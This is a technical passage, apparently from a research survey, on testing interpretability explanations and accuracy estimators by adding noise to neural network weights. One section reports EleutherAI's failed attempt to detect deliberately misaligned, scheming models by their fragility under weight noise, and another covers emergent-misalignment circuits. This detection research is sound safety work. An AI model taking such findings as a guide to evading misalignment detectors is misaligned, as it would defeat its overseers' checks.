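ARC used its analysis to build by hand a version of $M_{2,2}$ that is always right. All four entries of $W^{hh}$ are 1 or −1, so $a_1 = a_2 = b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and all the output weights are 1 or −1, so *u* = *v* = 2. The two regions where both neurons are active shrink to nothing, and Δ is $2(x_0 - x_1)$ for every input.

Adding independent, symmetric noise to $W^{hh}$ alone pushes each of the four entries out of its range half the time, because each sits exactly at its lower limit (−1 for the two negative entries and 1 for the two positive ones). All four conditions therefore hold in only 1 copy in 16, however small the noise. If the input weights also receive Gaussian noise of the same size, the tester has to rescale each copy before checking the conditions, and the share falls to about 1 in 30.

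When $x_0$ is positive, neuron 1 is active above the line $x_1 = a_1 x_0$ and neuron 2 is active below the line $x_1 = b_2 x_0$. If the noise makes $a_1$ larger than $b_2$, neither neuron is active in the wedge between the two lines, so both logits are zero and the outputs tie. This happens in half the copies. When $x_0$ is negative, a similar wedge appears if $a_2$ is larger than $b_1$, again in half the copies. The two events are independent, so a quarter of the copies have both wedges, half have one and a quarter have neither.

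These wedges hardly affect accuracy. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.01, and ties going to the first position as in most software, the copies are wrong on about 0.11% of inputs on average. But an estimator that always uses the formula for two active neurons will underestimate the error rate on a side with a silent wedge by 29% on average.

A small change to the parent avoids the problem. Setting $a_1 = a_2 = 0.9$ and $b_1 = b_2 = 1.1$, with the same output weights, also gives a network that is right on every input, because the coefficients in the regions with two active neurons are equal. At σ = 0.01, every entry is ten standard deviations inside its range, so ARC's conditions hold in practically every copy. The copies' average error rate is 0.09%. The two parents give identical answers and their noisy copies are almost equally accurate, but the conditions hold in only 1 in 16 copies of the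 original parent.

In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) set a network's weights to carry out an explicit procedure for classifying textures, then limit how far further training can move them. They expect the trained network to "roughly" retain its interpretation because its weights stay close to those of a known algorithm. This is reasonable if the interpretation tolerates small changes to the weights, but the interpretation of the first hand-built network and ARC's exact conditions can fail under arbitrarily small changes.

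### How finely to describe the mechanism

For very small noise on $W^{hh}$, the share of copies of ARC's hand-built network that keep its mechanism depends on what counts as the mechanism:

| Description | Share of copies that fit it |
|---|---|
| All ten weights have the right signs | Almost all |
| No wedge of inputs leaves both hidden neurons silent | 1 in 4 |
| ARC's size conditions hold | 1 in 16 |
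| Every answer is right | Almost none |

The natural description to use when testing an estimator is the coarsest one that includes every condition the estimator relies on. For example, an estimator that uses the formula for two active neurons needs copies without silent wedges, but the copies don't have to meet every size condition.

Researchers have disagreed about the same question in modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. They found that some networks place the two inputs on a circle and add their angles (the "clock" solution), while others average the two positions (the "pizza" solution), and they treated these as different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that they are two versions of one algorithm. In both, each neuron responds to a set of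 possible answers that are neighbours when you step around the circle by a fixed amount, and the network picks the answer that the active neurons' sets have in common. If noise turned a clock network into a pizza network, an estimator that depends on how the angles combine would fail, but one based on these sets might still work.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an interpretation without specifying what it is. They make variants of network A by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether each variant's activations are more similar to those of A or of network B. They do the same with variants of B. The score is 1 if each variant is equally likely to be closer to either network, and 0 if it is always closer to the one it came from. They tested six hand-written algorithms for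 checking whether a list is a permutation, with 100 variants of each. The four algorithms that sort the list scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, and 0.01 when compared with the two that count its entries. The score of 0.43 suggests that similarity of mechanism is a matter of degree. Sun and Toneva define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that definitions without one have absurd consequences.

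### Changing the activations

Researchers can check conditions on the weights only when someone has worked out what each weight does. For larger networks, they more often intervene on activations. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs and replace the activations of some neurons in the first run with those from the second. If those neurons carry the relevant information, the output should change to match the second input.

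According to the partial explanation of $M_{16,10}$, the activations of its two nearly isolated neurons should add up to the largest number so far, or to zero if no number has been positive. A tester can check this by replacing both activations after five inputs with those from another sequence, then continuing with the original one. The sum should then equal the largest number among the other sequence's first five and those read from the original since the swap. Stray connections created by the noise will make the sum deviate from this value, and the size of the deviation measures how much of the circuit survives.

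A tester can also keep the parent's circuit fixed and run it alone in each copy. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, did this with models altered by further training instead of noise. They found 72 attention heads (components that move information between words) that the language model Llama-7B uses to track which object is in which box. They then replaced each remaining head's output with its average. The 72 heads alone matched the full model's accuracy of 66%. In a version trained further on conversations, the same heads reached 97% of that version's full accuracy, and in two versions trained on arithmetic, they reached 89% and 88%. Random sets of 72 heads scored close to zero.

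However, the arithmetic models' accuracy had risen to 82%, while the original heads reached only 72% or 73% in them. When Prakash and colleagues searched these models again, they found circuits of about 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. The ratio can therefore be high even when a mechanism has gained many new parts. It is also a perfect 1 if a noisy copy's accuracy falls to 20% and the circuit alone scores 20%, so the tester should publish both accuracies.

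Another option is to move activations between models. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three versions of one language model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, which made them give harmful answers on other subjects too. Three attention heads ranked among the five most important in all three versions. To find out whether these heads do the same job in each, Haseeb and Tahir replaced their outputs in one version with those from another and calculated

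$$\text{recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{removed}}}{S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here *S* is the model's preference for a harmful reply over a harmless one, and "removed" means that the heads' outputs come from the model before the harmful training. A recovery of 1 means that the borrowed outputs work as well as the model's own. The averages ranged from 0.59 to 1.19 on only nine pairs of replies. The ratio becomes erratic when removing the heads has little effect, so the averages exclude cases where the denominator was close to zero.

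Their control for head removal, which reverts random heads from the same layers, is worth copying. In the finance version, reverting the five most important heads to the original model's outputs cut the rate of harmful answers from 50.7% to 12.5%, while reverting random heads raised it to 55.3%. The medical result was weaker. The rate fell from 38.9% to 22.9% with the most important heads reverted, and to 33.5% with random heads.

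Moving activations between a parent network and a mildly noisy copy is too easy a test when both process the same input, because the activations are nearly the same whatever the neurons do. Using activations from a different input makes the test harder to pass, because the output then has to change in a particular way.

Searching each copy for its circuit and comparing the results can create differences that don't matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to extract 75 circuits from five language models for a sequence-copying task, varying only how common the words were. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but so did circuits from repeated searches with words of the same frequency. Connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core of connections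 shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow two rules, disabled components to confirm that the rules relied on different parts of the network, and found that the circuit search could distinguish the rules. Tests on noisy copies need a similar control, such as a copy whose circuit has been deliberately cut. Bayat Makou and colleagues also warn against keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components instead of only the selected ones, because doing so inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

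### Invariances and loss barriers

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) call two networks mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same input changes, out of a list the researcher has chosen. A network is invariant to a change if the change does not raise its loss. This test requires no access to the neurons, but it cannot distinguish two networks that use different internal methods and are invariant to the same changes.

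The list therefore has to contain informative changes. For ARC's networks, multiplying every input by the same positive constant is uninformative, because this never changes the answer of a ReLU network without biases. Adding a constant to every input and lowering the smallest input further are better tests, because they may change the network's answer even though they don't change which input is second largest.

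Lubana and colleagues used the definition to study loss barriers. There is no barrier on the straight line between weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ if, for every α between 0 and 1,

$$L\big((1-\alpha)w_1 + \alpha w_2\big) \le (1-\alpha)L(w_1) + \alpha L(w_2)$$

Researchers trained some image classifiers on ordinary photographs and others on photographs with a small added box whose position indicated the correct label. The classifiers trained with boxes relied on the box, while the others relied on the photograph. Curved paths of low loss between the two kinds were easy to find, but straight ones were not, even after the researchers reordered one network's neurons to match the other's.

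They also took classifiers that relied on the box and trained them further on pictures without it. With small or medium training steps, there was usually no barrier between the old weights and the new, and the classifiers still relied on the box. In one such case, 60% of the original training pictures had a box, and the further training used 2,500 pictures without one. After that training, accuracy was 98.4% with the box in the right place and 23.6% with it in a random place. When the researchers swapped the photograph but kept the box, the classifier still gave the answer the box indicated 83.4% of the time. Large training steps produced a barrier, and the classifiers stopped relying on the box.

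From this they conjecture that if a barrier remains after allowing for symmetries, the two networks must use different mechanisms. They prove this only for a simplified network with one hidden layer. Symmetries have to be allowed for because there can be a barrier even between a network and a rescaled version of itself. For example, a neuron with input and output weights of 1 is equivalent to one with weights of 10 and 0.1. Halfway between them the weights are 5.5 and 0.55, which makes the path through the neuron about three times as strong as in either original. There is also some support from language models. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) cites work in which models without a straight low-loss path between them generalised in different ways.

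The absence of a barrier does not prove that two networks work alike. Lubana and colleagues point out that in a linear network, the average of any two exact solutions is also an exact solution, whatever input features each relies on. The test is even weaker for noisy copies, because the noise is only half as large halfway along the line from the parent to a copy. Near a minimum, the loss at that point has risen by a quarter as much as in the copy, and the definition allows half, so every mildly noisy copy passes. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight low-loss paths are common between networks that shared the early part of their training, and a noisy copy shares all of its parent's training.

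In ARC's hand-built network, for example, the error rate grows almost exactly in proportion to the noise along the line from the parent to a copy, so there is no noticeable barrier. But in 15 out of 16 copies, at least one size condition fails as soon as the weights move away from the parent's.

### Reported circuits that jump

Many descriptions of a mechanism depend on a threshold, so a tiny change in the weights can change them abruptly. The 1-in-16 survival rate is an extreme case. He and colleagues study the size of the smallest circuit, which is the smallest set of components for which interchange interventions succeed more than, say, 90% of the time. If the best set of three components succeeds 90.1% of the time, the reported size is 3. If a little noise lowers that rate to 89.9%, the size becomes 4 or more.

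Such jumps occurred during training. In one small recurrent network, the circuit size fell from 4 to 3 between two checkpoints that both had 100% accuracy. In a language model with a threshold of 95%, the size went from 2 to 3 and back to 2 over the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. Separately trained networks with the same accuracy also had circuits of different sizes.

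A jump also makes the reported size expensive to establish. He and colleagues prove that any procedure that wrongly confirms a claim with probability at most *q*, and is sure to confirm it when it is true, needs on average at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/q)}{D^*}$$

interventions. *D*\* is the information that one intervention gives, on average, to separate the true mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim is false. For the claim that some set of three components exceeds 90%, this depends only on how far the best set is above 90%. With *q* = 5%, the formula requires at least 1,300 interventions if its success rate is 92%, 5,200 if it is 91% and about 540,000 if it is 90.1%. Near the threshold, halving the distance quadruples the cost, which is the inverse-square law that He and colleagues describe. Their own procedure needed between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum.

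The usual shortcut is to measure many candidate sets on the same batch of prompts and report any that exceed the threshold. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method still confirmed it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000.

Showing that a particular set works takes much less computation than showing that no smaller set does. In language models of up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 claims that some set of a given size was enough, using 32 to 45,000 interventions each. Ruling out every pair of heads took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. A tester with many noisy copies should therefore measure the success rate of the parent's circuit in each copy and report that rate instead of a circuit size.

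### A check to run on a sample of copies

The following procedure combines the more useful tests. It should use separate copies from those in the final score.

1. Before drawing any copies, list what the estimator assumes about the parent, such as which connections are close to zero and which neurons hold the running maximum. Set a tolerance for each assumption.
2. Draw 50 copies at each noise scale under consideration. Include the parent as a control that should pass, and a few copies with the circuit deliberately cut as controls that should fail.
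3. Rescale each copy to the form in which the conditions apply, and record how far each weight is from its limit. A list of passes and failures would hide copies that are only just on one side.
4. Swap the activations of the relevant neurons between different inputs, with at least 1,000 pairs of inputs per copy. Compare the results with the parent's and with swaps of randomly chosen neurons. At a success rate of 90%, 1,000 pairs give a standard error of about one percentage point.
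5. Compare the copy's accuracy with the parent's on altered inputs, for example with a constant added to every number, and separately on sequences where the largest number comes first or last.
6. Plot the share of copies that pass against the noise scale. If all 50 pass, the true failure rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence.

A test of an explanation of the parent should use noise small enough that most copies pass. The goal of ARC's challenge is to estimate accuracy, however, so its main score should include every copy, whether or not the mechanism survived. The tester can also report errors separately for copies that pass and copies that fail. Large errors only on the failing copies suggest that the explanation is correct but too narrow. If errors are also large on the passing copies, the noise did not cause them, and the researcher should look for a mistake in the explanation or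 in how the estimate was derived from it.

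## What weight noise does to large language models

A large language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It has billions of weights, while ARC's test networks have at most 1,408. Adding noise to a language model is just as easy, but the copies behave differently. As σ grows, scores on most tasks hardly change until σ reaches a threshold, and then the scores collapse.

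Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, measured this on three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They added equal Gaussian noise to all the weights and tested the copies on general knowledge, school mathematics, programming and refusing harmful requests. These are the programming scores of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

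| Noise scale σ | Programming score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.0055 | 0.11 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

The mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the general knowledge score at 0.76 up to noise of σ = 0.0015. Chen and colleagues call this flat region a basin. It is wider for easier tasks and for larger models. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 has no clear basin, and the 32-billion version's basin is nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion version's.

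They also searched for the most damaging direction of the same length as a typical random one. Moving the weights along it destroyed all four abilities at the smallest step they plotted.

Chen and colleagues took 100,000 random samples to find out how many directions are flat. They report with 99% confidence that at σ = 0.01, over 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's score on one safety benchmark exactly unchanged. That noise scale is doubtful and may be a misprint for 0.001. The same model solved no programming problems at σ = 0.006, and the paper reports that its raw safety score is constant only up to 0.001. The paper also gives another noise scale as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another.

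### A narrow range for testing

For Qwen2.5-7B's programming score, the usable range of σ is only about 0.003 to 0.0055. Doubling σ at each step of a sweep is too coarse here, because going from 0.003 to 0.006 drops the score from 0.80 to 0. Steps of about 10% would be safer.

Even within this range, a constant guess may be hard to beat, because Chen and colleagues observed that different random directions gave nearly identical curves.

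A quantity that changes smoothly may be a better target than a task score. A model that always picks its most likely token gives the same answer until another token overtakes it, so its score can stay flat while the probabilities change. Chen and colleagues found that measures based on likelihood change gradually. In a model with 127 million parameters, the average loss rose from 3.05 without noise to 3.07 at σ = 0.005, 3.13 at 0.01, 3.68 at 0.02 and 6.08 at 0.03. Doubling σ from 0.005 to 0.01 roughly quadrupled the rise in loss, as the curvature formulas predict, but doubling it again multiplied the rise by about eight.

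With a target like this, a tester can use noise well below the threshold. But the copies' overall losses may still be nearly identical if the curvature is spread over many directions. A better target than overall loss is probably the average probability a model gives to the correct answers on one task, because noise can help with some tasks while harming others.

### Copies that beat the parent

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that many noisy copies of a large language model do better than the parent on particular tasks. They define the solution density as the probability that a random copy improves the parent's score by at least a margin *m*:

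$$\delta(m) = \mathbb{P}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\right]$$

Here θ is the parent's weights and *s* is the score on one task. They set σ to 0.005 and tested 500 copies of each of several Qwen2.5 models. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the share of copies that matched or beat the parent rose from 0% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters to 64% for the one with 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. The share that improved by a margin of 5% also rose with model size.

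They describe these copies as specialists, because the ones that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others. To measure this, they ranked the copies on each of *M* = 7 tasks and calculated

$$\mathcal{D} = 1 - \frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j \ne k} C_{jk}$$

where $C_{jk}$ is the correlation between the copies' ranks on tasks *j* and *k*. The result is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every task and about 1 if the rankings are unrelated. It increased with model size.

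This can be true even if the basin is flat, because, as Gan and Isola point out, the training loss is an average over many kinds of text. If noise makes a model better at chemistry and worse at arithmetic, the average may hardly move. Countdown also leaves much more room to improve than the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used. Qwen2.5-3B solves only about one Countdown puzzle in ten, whereas Qwen2.5-7B already did well on those benchmarks.

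A flat basin alone would also produce some of the thicket results. If a copy is exactly as good as its parent, and the noise only changes which borderline questions it gets right, it will match or beat the parent at least half the time, because ties count. A density of 60% or 64% at *m* = 0 is not far above that. The smallest model's low densities fit too, since σ = 0.005 ruins a model with no clear basin but may be mild for one with 32 billion parameters. Part of the trend with size may therefore come from using the same σ for every model.

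The measure of specialisation, $\mathcal{D}$, has a similar weakness, because it can be close to 1 without any specialists. If all the copies are equally good, luck determines their ranking on each task, so the rankings on different tasks are unrelated. In a small model, strong noise damages every ability at once, which makes the rankings agree and lowers $\mathcal{D}$. A tester can check for real specialists by splitting each task's questions in half and ranking the copies on each half. Specialists should rank similarly on both.

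Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. When they trained it on several types of curve, its noisy copies continued the same curve in many different ways, and some fitted a given test curve better than the parent did. When they trained it only on straight lines, the parent was already nearly perfect on them, and noise could not improve it. ARC trained $M_{16,10}$ on a single task, so there is little reason to expect many specialists among its noisy copies.

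### The same gains without touching the weights

Gan and Isola drew 5,000 noisy copies of a model with σ between 0.001 and 0.003, kept the 50 that scored best on 200 example questions, and took a vote among their answers to each new question. On Countdown, this raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B from 10.8% to 63.6%.

Some of the improvement comes from better formatting rather than better reasoning. On GSM8K, voting by copies of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gained 12.3 percentage points from questions that the parent had answered wrongly. Another 19.0 points came from questions that the parent had answered correctly but in a format that the marking program rejected.

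In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* that most of the gains do not require noise throughout the network. They worked mainly with OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. Adding noise to all the weights, followed by selection and voting, raised its Countdown accuracy from 66.6% to 90.8%. Noise in any single block of layers recovered much of this gain. Within the first block, noise in just one component recovered at least 85% of it.

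They then left all the weights alone. Each member of the ensemble was the original model with a fixed random number added to the logit of every token in its vocabulary:

$$\ell_i(x) = \ell(x) + \sigma\epsilon_i, \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The bias $\epsilon_i$ is the same for every question and at every step of the answer, so each member consistently favors certain tokens over others. Selection and voting worked as before. The last column of the table shows an even simpler method, in which the unchanged model answers each question 50 times with ordinary random sampling and the most common answer wins. All figures are percentages.

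| Task | Unchanged model | Weight noise | Logit bias | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 63.3 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 38.0 | 46.2 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.4 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

These ensembles came from 1,000 draws, or 2,000 for weight noise on Countdown. With 5,000 draws and Gan and Isola's original code, weight noise and logit biases did not differ significantly in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Logit biases were significantly better in three and significantly worse in the other three.

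A change in which answer a model favors can look like a gain in skill. In a chemistry task that involves sorting reactions into ten classes, always choosing the most common class gives 31.9% accuracy. Weight noise combined with selection and voting raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 6.3% to 24.9%, but the ensemble chose the most common class in 76% of cases.

Ensembles also gain more than single copies do. On Countdown, Dufour and colleagues found that the best single copy of OLMo-3-7B beat the parent by 11 points on the 200 questions used for selection, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. On another 200 new questions, a sample of the selected copies averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen copies 69.4% and the parent 67.7%. Most of the apparent difference between copies was therefore specific to the questions used to select them.

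A tester who measures the spread on a small set of questions could badly overestimate it in the same way, so they should repeat the measurement on a second set before choosing σ.

### Why small weight noise looks like a change in the logits

Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity with a first-order approximation. For small σ, the logits of a noisy copy are

$$\ell_{\theta+\sigma\epsilon}(x) \approx \ell_\theta(x) + \sigma J(x)\epsilon$$

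where *J*(*x*) holds the slopes of the logits with respect to the weights. Wherever the noise enters the network, its leading effect is to add something to the logits. They checked the approximation at the positions in a text where noise changed the model's preferred token, counting how often the formula predicted the same new token:

| σ | Changes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 97.5% |
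| 0.001 | 89.7% |
| 0.002 | 75.9% |
| 0.004 | 47.2% |
| 0.006 | 25.3% |

The approximation works well at σ = 0.001, which they used for most of their experiments. It is poor at σ = 0.005, which Gan and Isola used to measure solution density, so it can't explain those measurements.

The experiments show that constant logit biases are enough to produce similar gains after selection and voting, but they don't show that weight noise produces constant biases. Any change inside a network can affect the answer only through the logits. The added term in the formula depends on the input *x*, while a random logit bias is the same for every input. A noisy copy could therefore use a damaged circuit on some inputs and still fit the linear formula.

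Dufour and colleagues accept that there may be useful structure around the trained weights, and note that they tested language models only up to seven billion parameters. But their results for an image model with 6.7 billion parameters are consistent with those for language. They added noise to its weights, retrained the final classifier for each copy, and tested the ensemble on two datasets that differed from the training data. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of images rose by at most one point, compared with five to six points for logit biases.

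Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) offer another explanation in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, published in November. They compared LoRA, a common method that adapts a model to a new task by training a small update to its weight matrices, with adding one constant vector to the hidden state after each layer. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, average accuracy was 74.6% with the constant vectors, 74.5% with LoRA and 62.0% for the original models. They conclude that the original model usually has the ability already and only needs to be moved into a state where it uses that ability, and they relate the experts in a thicket to such states. If the region of states that work is large, random noise will often move the model into it.

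Adding a constant vector inside the network is a less superficial change than adding a logit bias, because later layers process the vector together with the input, so its effect can differ between inputs. But Gröger and colleagues also leave the weights unchanged. Both studies raise the possibility that noisy copies of a language model differ more in which answers they prefer than in how they compute them.

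### A family of logit biases as a control

An estimator could score well on such a family by tracking only output preferences. A tester can check for this by building a second family from the unchanged parent, giving each member a different logit bias. Each member's internal computation matches the parent's until their answers diverge and the member starts processing different text. Tasks with one-token answers, such as multiple-choice questions, avoid this problem.

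The simplest version uses random Gaussian biases, as Dufour and colleagues did, with a scale that gives about the same mean accuracy and spread as the noisy family. A more informative version matches each member to a particular noisy copy. For copy *i*, the change in the logits on input *x* splits into an average over inputs and a remainder:

$$\ell_i(x) - \ell(x) = \bar{\Delta}_i + r_i(x)$$

Gröger and colleagues split the changes that LoRA makes to hidden states in the same way. Here, the tester would proceed as follows:

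1. Run the parent and each noisy copy on a few thousand questions, and average the change in the logits to get $\bar{\Delta}_i$.
2. Add $\bar{\Delta}_i$ to the parent's logits to make a matched member of the bias family.
3. Measure the accuracy of both on a separate set of questions.
4. Calculate *R*², the share of the variance in the noisy copies' accuracies that the matched members' accuracies explain.
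5. Score the estimator on both families.

If *R*² is 0.9, a method that uses only the average logit change can reach a mean squared error one tenth that of the constant guess. A good score on the noisy family would then be weak evidence that an estimator can track changes inside the network. If *R*² is close to zero, the effect of the noise depends mostly on the input, and the family is a better test. An estimator that does well on the biases but badly on the noisy copies probably handles the output stage correctly but fails to account for something earlier in the network.

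Nobody appears to have published this comparison, though it would take very little compute for $M_{16,10}$. The model's bias has ten numbers, one for each position, but only nine degrees of freedom, because adding the same amount to all ten changes nothing. A full quadratic in nine variables has only 55 coefficients, so a short regression should predict accuracy well across the bias family when the biases are small. An estimator that can't beat the regression there captures little about the outputs.

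The bias family is also useful for checking tests of whether a copy kept its parent's mechanism. Such a test should find no change in any member, so any change it reports is a false alarm.

### Local volume and misaligned models

Some researchers have hoped to identify misaligned models by how they respond to weight noise. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, studied a network's local volume, which is the probability of randomly drawing weights that behave like the trained ones. A model whose behaviour changes a lot under a little noise has a low local volume. The researchers suspected that scheming or otherwise unusual behaviour might be more fragile than ordinary behaviour, in which case misaligned models would have lower volumes.

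Their method draws random directions in weight space. Along each one, it finds how far the weights must move before the model's output probabilities differ from the original by a fixed amount, such as a KL divergence of 0.01 (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). It then calculates the volume from these distances. In a space with *d* dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of the *d*-th power of the distance, so the few directions in which the weights can move farthest can account for most of the result.

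EleutherAI tested this on POSER, a benchmark that includes models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Earlier work on the benchmark had separated aligned from misaligned models by adding noise to their activations, and EleutherAI confirmed that strong activation noise changed the misaligned models more. With weight noise, the misaligned models instead changed slightly less than the aligned ones on average, and the difference was too small to classify the models reliably. The two methods still gave different results when EleutherAI restricted the weight noise to the layer where activation noise had worked.

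A second trial, on detecting unusual inputs, also failed. The researchers scored detectors by the chance that an unusual input ranks above a normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. Treating inputs with a small local volume as unusual scored 0.38, and a more elaborate version scored 0.57. The best method that used activations directly scored 0.76. EleutherAI has no current plans to continue this work.

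A model's sensitivity to weight noise is thus a poor guide to its internal computation, at least in these trials. However, the procedure suggests a way to set the noise scale σ for a language model, which is to increase it until the copies' output probabilities differ from the parent's by a chosen average amount. This works even where task scores are flat. Using one σ for the whole family is better than rescaling each copy to the same divergence, because rescaling would remove some of the differences that the estimator has to predict.

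## Testing explanations with altered weights

A tester can compare an estimated accuracy with the true one, but many explanations can't be checked this way because nobody knows what the correct explanation is. An explanation may be a heatmap of the pixels behind an image classifier's answer, a circuit, or a list of features the network detects.

Altering a network's weights allows two checks of an explanation. The explanation should change if the alteration changes how the network computes its answer, and it should stay the same if the computation does. Either check alone is easy to pass, because a heatmap generated at random each time passes the first and a heatmap that never changes passes the second.

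### Replacing trained weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. The simplest kind of heatmap, the gradient, shows how much the score for an answer changes when each pixel changes slightly. Their main test has four steps:

1. Compute the heatmap for an image with the trained network.
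2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random values and compute the heatmap again.
3. Continue downwards, one layer or block at a time, until no trained weights are left.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. They measured the similarity between the two heatmaps by the rank correlation of pixel importance, with and without the sign, and by two measures from image processing. One of these, structural similarity (SSIM), compares small patches of the heatmaps.

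The gradient and GradCAM both passed. GradCAM uses gradients to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back to the input, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed however much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's heatmap by Guided BackProp's, also failed.

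Integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible when several blocks of the network were random, and the rank correlation computed on absolute values stayed high. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so the image can remain visible even when the gradient is noise.

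Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. Guided BackProp still marked most of a handwritten digit as important, although the digit's shape had nothing to do with its label. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures.

### Objections and revised tests

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that Guided BackProp did much better on a different test, where it clearly beat the gradient methods that had passed the randomisation test. For each method, they blurred regions of an image, starting with those the heatmap marked as most important, and measured how fast the network's score for its answer fell.

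One reason for the disagreement is that SSIM rewards noise. For two patches *A* and *B*, it includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which makes the factor close to zero. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so their heatmaps score well whether or not they reflect the weights.

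Another reason is that a lot of information survives when only the top layers are random. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a correct heatmap should still leave the lake blank. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of neurons has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that if the large activations make a positive total contribution to a neuron with random weights, the total from the small ones matches or exceeds it at most about 3% of the time.

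They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a heatmap at all, but that it shouldn't be used to rank methods. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided BackProp passed the test.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two revised tests. One, the smooth version, averages each heatmap over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing, and randomises the network from the bottom up. This reduced the largest gap in SSIM between methods only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

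The efficient version doesn't compare the two heatmaps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes when the whole network is random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here *e* is the original heatmap, $\hat{e}$ is the heatmap from the random network, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the heatmap's values. A positive *q* means the heatmap became more disordered, as it should if it reflects the network. This test ranked Guided BackProp above the gradient methods, reversing the result from 2018, but no method was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset. Random heatmaps scored lower than in the original test, though not always last. The heatmaps from all the real methods changed to some degree, so Hedström and colleagues consider every real method to pass when the test is treated as yes-or-no.

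They then used weight noise to measure how reliable the tests of explanation methods are. They multiplied every weight by a random Gaussian factor, which is a form of magnitude-aware noise. A reliable test should rank the explanation methods the same way after minor noise, but its scores should change after disruptive noise. They did the same with noise on the inputs and combined the results into a reliability score from 0 to 1. One of the revised tests scored highest in each of 16 comparisons, but all the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74, and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

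### Methods that search for an explanation

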